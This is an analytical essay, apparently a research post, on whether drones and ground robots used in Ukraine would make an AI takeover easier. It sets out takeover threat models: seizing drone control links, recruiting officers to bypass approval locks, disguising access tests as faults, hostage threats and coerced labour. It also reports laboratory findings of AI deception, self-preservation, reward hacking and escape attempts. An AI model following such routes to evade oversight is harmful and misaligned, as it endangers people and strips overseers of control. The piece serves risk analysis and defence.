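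Other writers see no reason why a precise, long-range weapon should permanently favour one side. RussellThor expects drones to make riflemen at the front obsolete, so an attacker would have to expose far fewer soldiers. Some people who replied doubt that the war in Ukraine is a good guide to how better-equipped armies would fight. One says that neither side there has a strong air force, and compares them to two armies fighting with bayonets because they have run out of ammunition. Another argues that high-flying aircraft would destroy the machines that carry supplies to the small drones, so whoever won the air war would decide where those drones could operate. RussellThor thinks decoys and low flight would protect many of them.

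Ukraine's recent offensives count against the simplest version of the defender's case. UNITED24 Media's *800+ Km² Retaken, Russian Plans Broken, 15 Km Underground* reports Zelensky's statement that three offensives in 2026 retook more than 800 square kilometres. Ukraine says it recovered 277 square kilometres in one of them, Operation Vivaldi, with drones and ground robots as its main striking force.

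So attackers can make progress with drones, but these gains were slow. Vivaldi lasted from March to mid-October, so Ukraine gained little more than one square kilometre a day. The full 800 square kilometres is about 0.13% of the country. The offensives also included an assault that travelled 15 km underground, hidden from drones overhead.

On this evidence, drones are more useful to an AI for defending a site than for conquering a country. A surprise attack could be an exception, because the defenders would not have prepared their positions. Any loyal force that still had its own drones would have the same advantage in defense, and it might use them to hold power plants and factories that the AI needed.

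### Ground taken by machines alone

Flying drones can make a field too dangerous to cross, but occupying it takes a force on the ground. Ukraine has begun to use ground robots for this. Zelensky announced in his 13 April address, *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace* (2026), that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry or Ukrainian losses, and that the Russian soldiers had surrendered.

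Zelensky said Kyiv had seized a Russian position with drones and robots, but he did not say where it was or how large. In The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026), experts call the announcement mainly a public-relations move. Ivan Stupak, a military analyst and former Ukrainian security officer, thinks the position was probably small and secondary, but that the next one might be larger.

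Zelensky called the capture the first of the war, which is doubtful. Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* (2026) describes an assault without infantry the previous July. In Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces use ground robots to seize enemy position, capture Russian soldiers*, a brigade claims to have cleared positions in the Kharkiv region with machines alone. It adds that its forces then secured the fortifications, which apparently means it sent soldiers to stay there.

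The Decoder (2026) points out that "unmanned" doesn't mean "autonomous". People steer these robots from bunkers or armoured vehicles. This offers only limited reassurance about a takeover, because an AI with access to the control link could steer them itself. But it could not use the link to change a battery or free a robot from the mud.

Ground robots rarely last long enough to hold a position without such help. Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, reports that most last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy finds and destroys them. After robots clear a trench, soldiers have to hold it or at least replace the batteries. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research body, mentions an exception, a robot with a machine gun that reportedly held a position for about 45 days, though people may have serviced it during that time.

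The number of positions that ground robots can hold depends on how long each robot lasts. According to the military journalist David Axe, Ukraine's former defence minister expected 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, a rate of about 50,000 a year. If one robot held each position and lasted one day, that supply would cover about 137 positions, or one every 7 km along a 1,000 km front. If each robot lasted 45 days, it would cover about 6,200, or one every 160 metres. Both position counts are too high, because most of the robots carry supplies.

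The use of ground robots has grown. Zelensky's figure of 22,000 missions in three months is about 240 a day. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 in August alone, or about 800 a day. But much of this growth is in transport. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) cites nearly 168,000 supply missions recorded by one module of Ukraine's battle-management system.

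Defence24 also describes what may be the largest robot assault so far. In late October 2026, Ukraine reportedly sent 28 armed or explosive-laden ground robots against Russian positions. Russian sources say that their reconnaissance spotted the robots and that drones destroyed them all. Ukraine has not confirmed the number or the result. Axe accepts that the attack probably failed but expects later ones to do better. He notes that robots succeeded in Vivaldi, and that Ukraine will keep using them because it is short tens of thousands of trained infantry.

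Holding a country is a much larger task than holding a trench, because an occupier has to search buildings, guard roads, question people and distribute food. More than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered to uncrewed systems last winter, according to the Lowy Institute, so people will obey an armed machine at close range. But those soldiers walked to Ukrainian lines, where people took them prisoner.

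### Unprotected civilians

Most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns attacks on soldiers, and some forum writers argue that this makes drones look weaker than they are. Armies need skilled pilots and good software because their targets hide, shoot back or have armour, which is mostly not true of civilians. If an attacker didn't care whom it killed, today's software might be good enough, and drones could become weapons of mass destruction. The attacker could also choose any town, so the defender would have to protect them all.

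Some critics argue that drones would add little because states could already kill civilians in large numbers with older and cheaper weapons. This is a good objection when the attacker is a government, but a weaker one when it is an AI, which can use only the weapons it is able to command. Older weapons mostly need people to fire them. Other critics doubt that anyone could bring enough drones close to a city without being discovered. Some think that such a force would mainly deter attacks, as nuclear weapons do, since drones have been much better at keeping enemies out than at conquering them.

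Neither side of this debate shows that drones would be enough for a takeover. If each of the 820,000 drones in the earlier estimate killed ten people, a rate far above anything seen in Ukraine, 8.2 million people would die, or about 0.1% of humanity. The survivors would include nearly every soldier and engineer in the world, and they would know what had attacked them.

Threatening a massacre might achieve more than carrying one out. An AI that could credibly threaten a large city might force a government to leave its data centres alone, at least for as long as the drones lasted. This is the strongest reason to think that unprotected civilians would make a drone force more powerful. But the AI would be holding the city hostage without controlling the country, and the government would immediately start looking for a way to free the city.

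### Guarding data centres and power plants

An AI that had revealed itself would need to protect the computers it ran on. Drones are well suited to part of this job because the sites don't move, the AI could prepare in advance, and troops approaching over open ground would face the same danger from drones as troops in Ukraine.

Constant patrols would be impractical. If each flight lasts f minutes, then keeping n drones in the air around the clock takes

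F = 1,440 × n / f

flights a day. With flights of 20 minutes, ten drones over one site would need 720 flights a day, each followed by a fresh battery. It would be easier to keep charged drones on the ground and launch them when sensors detected an attack. Automatic launchers would make this possible without crews, until the drones ran out.

The AI would still find it hard to keep the site intact. If a loyal army sent 50 long-range drones at the site, and the AI stopped them at the rates Ukraine achieved in the two November raids, between 7 and 12 would get through. A city can survive that, but a data centre might lose its cooling or its power supply. Governments also have ballistic missiles and high-flying aircraft, which small interceptors can't stop.

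Instead of attacking the building, attackers could cut its power lines, gas pipeline or fibre-optic cables. The newest interceptors fly a little over 30 km, so one launch site could cover about 60 km of a line that runs past it. A 300 km line would need at least five sites, each with its own radar, power and protection.

The AI's best defence might be to have copies of itself in many places, including data centres that governments were unwilling to destroy. Drones would then only have to increase the attacker's losses. If that made a government hesitate for a few weeks, the AI might have time for the rest of its plan. This is the modest task in Karnofsky's version of the argument, and commandeered drones could plausibly do it.

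### The economy that keeps the AI running

A data centre needs constant electricity, and people supply it by running power stations, repairing lines, delivering fuel and replacing failed equipment. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI therefore could not safely kill humanity until robots could do all the work the AI depends on. If it acted sooner, it might shut down when the grid failed.

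Weapons don't help solve this problem. An FPV drone can destroy a transformer but can't install one. Ground robots come closer to solving it, but they rely on people to load and repair them.

According to the forum post, robots would have to build more robots until the replacement economy was roughly the size of the present one. The post describes chip factories as the main difficulty and gives about a year as a guess for the whole process. That seems very fast. If the AI began with 100,000 capable robots and needed a billion within a year, the number would have to double about 13 times, or once every 27 days, including the time to mine the metals and build the factories.

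The post acknowledges an important gap in the infrastructure argument. An AI that wanted power over people could make them work for it instead of killing them, and would then need no robots of its own. Weapons would become useful again, for forcing people to run the power stations.

Forced labour of this kind would be fragile. The AI could threaten engineers, but every engineer it killed would leave it with fewer people who could do the job. Skilled workers can also sabotage equipment in ways that guards don't notice. An AI might notice more than human guards, because it could understand the machinery as well as the engineers did and watch every sensor at once. It would have more trouble with suppliers abroad, because chip-making depends on specialized firms in several countries and the AI's drones might reach only one of those countries.

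How soon this would matter depends on what runs out first. Drones would be gone in weeks, and a power station might run short of fuel nearly as fast. Chips can work for several years, so an AI that held a few well-supplied sites would not need new chips right away. It could use that time to build robots to replace its workers, or to persuade people elsewhere to trade with it.

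## Whether ready weapons lower the capability a takeover needs

An AI that could persuade people to run its power stations might also persuade them to guard its data centres, and would then have less use for drones. This possibility casts doubt on the argument's first premise, that a takeover needs physical force. It also affects the conclusion, because a new supply of weapons changes little if an AI could have won as easily without them.

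### Hired people and civilian machines

Some forum writers object that an AI wouldn't need armed machines to take over if it could hire mercenaries, or get ordinary people to act for it through payment, persuasion or deception. They also argue that drones wouldn't be enough for a takeover, because they soon run out and can't keep a power station going.

The simplest way for an AI to get people's help would be to pay them. Suppose an AI earns money online and uses it to set up a company. The company rents a warehouse, orders generators, pays an electrician to install them and hires a security firm. These are ordinary jobs, and nobody doing them needs to know that an AI runs the company. An AI could probably build much of the headquarters Karnofsky describes this way.

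Paying people to fight would be harder. A night guard will turn away burglars but is unlikely to shoot at police officers who arrive with a warrant. A court can also freeze the company's bank account, and most of the guards will go home when their pay stops.

Accomplices also make discovery more likely. If each person who knows the truth has an independent 2% chance of reporting it (an invented figure), a plan has an 82% chance of staying secret with 10 accomplices and a 13% chance with 100.

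The AI could avoid much of this risk through deception, since people who don't know about a plan can't report it. Some forum writers doubt that many people would harm their own communities on a machine's orders. Others reply that people have already destroyed property in unrest that social media helped stir up. But such a crowd is hard to steer, and an AI could hardly rely on it to hold a building for a month.

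An AI that won over a government would also get its army. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that an AI might become a ruler's secret adviser in North Korea but would need an elected puppet in the United States. According to the post, though, such plans would be hard to synchronize across countries, so other AIs might take over elsewhere while the first was consolidating its hold on one country.

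An AI could also use civilian machines instead of weapons. Kyle Bogosian, who had served in an artillery unit, pointed out in a forum post on autonomous weapons that power plants also run on electronics, and that military equipment is generally harder to hack than civilian equipment. An AI might therefore find it easier to hack a factory or an electrical grid than a fleet of armed drones. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes an AI that has an automated laboratory make a virus.

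Attacks through civilian machines could kill a great many people, but few of these machines could stop soldiers from entering a data centre. The machines would be more useful for the manufacturing and transport that drones can't do. Most also need human staff, so the AI would still have to deal with people.

The first premise is therefore too strong. An AI could gain a lot of power without force, and it would need force only if people found out and tried to take the power back. Even then, their dependence on the AI might stop them. Weapons would matter most to an AI if people had found out what it was doing and could still manage without it.

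### Aguirre's case and the doubts about it

The debate over whether autonomous weapons matter for the risk of human extinction predates the drone war in Ukraine. Anthony Aguirre argued that they do in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies. He had the impression that parts of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, doubted that the subject was important.

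Part of Aguirre's case was that governments which had managed to agree on autonomous weapons would be better prepared to agree on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Both involve rival states, secrecy and systems that are hard to predict.

He also expected autonomous weapons to make large wars more likely. Suppose that replacing soldiers with machines saves N lives in a war but raises the probability of a nuclear war by Δ, and that a nuclear war would kill M people. The machines cost lives on average if

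Δ × M > N

If autonomous weapons save 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war kills one billion people, the low end of Aguirre's range, then a rise of 0.005 percentage points in the probability of nuclear war is enough to cancel out the lives saved. Nobody knows how much autonomous weapons would change that probability. Bogosian thought they could lower it, because a country can accept compensation for lost machines more easily than for dead soldiers.

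The part of Aguirre's case most relevant to takeover concerns weapons of mass destruction, which he defines as weapons that let one person directly cause many deaths without an army or similar support. He imagines tiny drones costing $100 each. If half of them killed someone and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. Aguirre was writing about states and terrorists, but if one person could use such a weapon without followers, an AI without followers might be able to use it too.

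Drones in service still cost far more per death than Aguirre's figure. Casualty claims suggest that Ukraine needed roughly 6.5 to 17 flights for each soldier killed or seriously wounded. At $1,000 a drone, that comes to between $6,500 and $17,000, not counting the crews. Even at $500 a drone, the cost would be at least eight times Aguirre's figure. Founders Pledge, an organization that advises donors, nevertheless says Ukraine's drones have almost reached that figure. Attacks on unprotected civilians would probably cost less per death.

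In the replies to Aguirre, a sceptic objected that $100 drones could fly only about 100 metres and that people would go indoors once an attack began. FPV drones, which cost more, have largely overcome the range limit, but people can still go indoors.

Bogosian considered the possibility of a hostile AI taking control of autonomous weapons, and gave three reasons not to worry much about it. A very advanced AI would have many other tools, such as manipulation, biotechnology and its own robots. A weapon that could reason as well as a soldier would be as suspicious of strange orders as a soldier would. Armed forces also protect their equipment well.

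His point about other tools is convincing for a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, but it doesn't apply to an AI that lacks some of those tools. Weapons that can recognize a suspicious order don't exist yet, since the software in current drones recognizes objects but can't judge whether an order makes sense. The Pentagon's testers have since cast doubt on his confidence in military security.

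One reader of Aguirre's LessWrong post doubted that a weapons treaty would help with AGI. The reader saw at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science or profitable services, where a treaty about warfare might be the wrong tool. Aguirre agreed that this was possible and replied that it made sense to plan for several outcomes. Civilian and military AI have since become less clearly separated, because the Pentagon now puts commercial models on its classified networks, where a model built for office work could end up advising on targets.

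Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, set aside the question of AGI and argue that autonomous weapons deserve attention as a nearer problem that requires fewer assumptions, partly because replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to go to war. That is a good reason to worry about the weapons, but it doesn't show that they make an AI takeover easier.

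### The easiest route to a takeover

The table compares the capability that each of two routes to a takeover requires. The threshold in each row is the lower of the two levels, and all the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Hired people | Weapons | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few connected weapons | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Weapons become somewhat easier to command | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| Weapons become much easier to command | 70 | 60 | 60 |
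| Weapons become somewhat easier to command, but loyal drones make hired people less useful | 78 | 75 | 75 |

Making weapons easier to command lowers the capability a takeover needs only if weapons become the easiest route. The easiest other route needs a capability of 70, so reducing the capability needed to command weapons from 90 to 75 changes nothing, while reducing it to 60 lowers the threshold by 10. In the last row, governments also use their drones to guard bases and data centres, so an AI would need more skill to win with hired people. The threshold then rises by 5, even though the weapons are easier to command than before.

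The table treats the routes as separate, but an AI could combine them. A combined plan has several steps, and the AI must manage all of them, so the capability it requires is that of the hardest step. If the steps of route r require d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ, then

c(r) = max(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

Suppose an AI would need a capability level of 70 to take over using only hired people, because it would have to recruit and hold together a small army, and 75 using only weapons, because it would have to break into a command system without help. It could instead recruit five officers who already have access to such a system, use their accounts to direct drones, and hide the plan until the attack begins. If these steps require 50, 55 and 60 respectively, the hardest one sets the threshold, which drops from 70 to 60. Weapons that are too hard for the AI to command without help can therefore still lower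 the threshold if a few people assist it.

The advantage depends on whom the AI recruits. By the earlier estimates, one Ukrainian drone crew would give it at most about two strike flights a day. An administrator of a nationwide battle-management system could give it influence over at least 10,000 flights a day, as long as the crews didn't notice.

A recruited officer also gets around some defences. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how protective barriers fail, notes that some pathways bypass individual barriers and that a barrier works only if it acts on the relevant mechanism in time. Encryption doesn't stop an officer who has a valid account, but a lock that required several independent people to approve each strike might. If such a lock raised the difficulty of directing the drones from 55 to 80, the combined route would require 80 and the threshold would return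 to 70.

Nobody can measure these levels of capability. But most drones still need someone to arm and launch them, so an AI would have trouble using weapons without human help, and a takeover that combines the two is more plausible today. If a military gave an AI command over drones, the AI would have fewer people to recruit. If the military also kept the drones charged and armed in automatic launchers, the AI might need no accomplices to start an attack.

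### When a weaker AI would try

A lower capability threshold for takeover is dangerous only if an AI attempts one. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sets out what would make an attempt rational for the AI. The AI must be able to make plans and follow them through, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough for the takeover to succeed and the power to be useful. Its incentives must favour the attempt overall.

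Ready weapons could shorten the time a takeover requires. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes has no reason to take over the world if that would take longer. Building a secret headquarters might take years, so it would appeal only to an AI whose goals extended that far into the future. If commandeering drones cut the time to months, an AI with shorter-term goals might also have a reason to try.

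In a later essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith explains the incentives with the example of an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and if she succeeds she will have to live on the run. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money under those conditions, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how happy she is in her job.

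An AI's choice can be written in the same terms. Let A be the value it puts on the power it would gain, I its dislike of what it would have to do on the way, F how bad failure would be for it, and B the value of carrying on as normal. With a probability of success p, an attempt is worthwhile if

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > B

so p has to be greater than

p* = (B + F) / (A − I + F)

With invented values of 100 for A, 10 for I, 50 for F and 20 for B, the threshold p* is 50%. An AI with a 30% chance of success would not attempt a takeover. If the available drones raised its chance to 60%, it would try, and would fail 40% of the time. An AI strong enough to have a 95% chance with or without the drones would try in both cases. The extra attempts would therefore come from weaker systems.

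Relying on weapons could also make a takeover less attractive to an AI. If training had given the AI a strong aversion to killing, so that I was 60 instead of 10, p* would rise to 78% and the AI with a 60% chance would not try. Carlsmith argues that an AI with many easy routes to power could probably find one that avoided whatever it disliked, but that an AI with few routes might not. If drones were a weak AI's only practical route, even an imperfect aversion to killing could be a useful safeguard.

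Carlsmith suggests that people could also make the AI more satisfied with its normal work, which raises B. A reply to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expresses pessimism about relying on an AI to help build its successors only because it expects to gain more by helping than by attempting a takeover. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might place almost no value on continuing its normal work. If B is zero in the example, p* drops to 36%, and the AI also has less reason to wait until it is stronger.

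Carlsmith calls shaping what an AI wants "motivation control" and shaping what it can do "option control". An army that connects its drones to one AI gives up some option control, so its safety depends more on the AI's motives, which the army has no reliable way to check.

### Early attempts as warnings

If a weak AI tried to take over and failed in public, people would learn of the danger while they could still act on it. But a lower capability threshold for takeover also leaves less time to prepare. Suppose AI capability is now 35 points and rises by 10 a year. It would reach a threshold of 70 in three and a half years, but a threshold of 60 in two and a half. If armies needed three years to install approval locks and divide their command keys, AI would reach the lower threshold six months before those defences were ready.

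An early attempt is more likely to fail visibly if it depends on human crews, who can notice strange orders and tell others about them. A small supply of drones also makes visible failure more likely, because the AI has to win before they run out. Carlsmith assumes that the AI judges its chances fairly well, but a weaker system might overrate them.

Large stockpiles in automatic launchers would make success more likely, especially if the same AI model worked in many headquarters. A modest aim, such as protecting one data centre while the rest of a plan went ahead, would also make success more likely. An AI might also test its access in small ways that looked like ordinary faults, and then wait. People would then have little warning, even if they saw every test.

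In AI policy, a "warning shot" is an event that shows how dangerous AI is, often by causing harm well short of extinction. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines how likely one is to succeed in the case of superintelligence. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives some reason for doubt, saying that the world has met earlier signs with "a collective shrug". An attack with real weapons would be much harder to dismiss than laboratory tests, in which AI systems have lied to their operators and tried to escape from their servers, but only some of the time and in contrived situations.

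An AI might gain control without an attack that people could react to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) with researchers on loss of control says it would probably not happen overnight with obvious alarms, but "Gradually, and then suddenly". An army that slowly stopped checking its AI's advice could lose control in this way.

### Failures that stay secret

Khursheed and Turner argue that failures of military AI may stay classified. The public would then miss a warning it would have received if the same failure had happened at a civilian company. Even a weakness as simple as the Predator drone's use of unencrypted video stayed out of public view for years.

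A government has a reason to hide a fault that its enemies could use. It may also misunderstand what happened. If a drone attacks its own side, investigators may blame jamming, bad data or a pilot's error, and one of these will usually be the right explanation. They would find signs of misalignment only if they looked for them, and with a current AI model they might not know what to look for.

Just Security's *The Double Black Box* describes the use of AI whose reasoning its users can't follow in national-security work that outsiders can't see. It says checking such systems will depend heavily on Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. Several of these can examine classified programmes but often can't publish what they find. They may also lack the technical staff to recognize a misaligned AI.

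Formal disclosure rules leave large gaps. The Senate's defence bill would require incident reports, but these might not cover software that only recommends targets. In Europe, a code of practice calls on developers of general-purpose AI to assess the danger of losing control of their systems (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). But the EU's AI Act, on which the code is based, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

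If armies reported failures confidentially to AI developers and allied governments, others could fix the same faults. But the public and rival armies wouldn't learn from those failures, and a rival might then make the same mistake with the same kind of model.

### What researchers have observed

No misaligned AI is publicly known to have tried to take command of weapons. Research on loss of control concerns more basic abilities and tendencies that such an attempt might involve. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight of these abilities and tendencies.

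Three of the reviewers rated each study independently. They asked whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole ability or tendency, and whether the result would apply outside the laboratory. They then chose a rating by majority vote. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some evidence for it but the evidence has serious weaknesses. This judgment is not an estimate of how likely loss of control is.

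| Property | Judgment | Relevance to a takeover with weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Hiding a plan from officers |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Recruiting people with access |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Resisting shutdown |
| Agency | Weakly plausible | Carrying out a long plan |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning a different goal from the intended one) | Weakly plausible | Having a reason to act against its operators |
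| Reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) | Weakly plausible | Passing military tests dishonestly |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Running copies in many places |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Recognizing that weapons are within reach |

The evidence on deception is the broadest. Several of the seven assessments found models that faked good behaviour or schemed against their instructions. It is unclear whether these models were pursuing goals of their own or repeating patterns that the artificial setting encouraged. The only two studies of autonomous replication have conflicting results. The best study of situational awareness found evidence against it, which matters because Carlsmith's framework requires an AI that understands its position well enough to see a path to power.

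None of the 19 studies did well when judged on whether its results apply in the real world. For the most dangerous abilities this may be unavoidable, since no responsible researcher would give an AI a working drone force to see what it would do. The reviewers also warn that they chose some studies partly for their influence. That favours striking results, but the evidence was still weak.

The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the systems behind the 2026 break-ins. Those break-ins are stronger evidence that AI agents can get into real networks, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face don't seem to have been seeking lasting power.

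Uuk and colleagues also leave out cases in which people hand decisions to AI until they can no longer oversee them. They concentrate on systems that actively resist control. Their findings are therefore little help in judging how easily an army might lose control through delegation.
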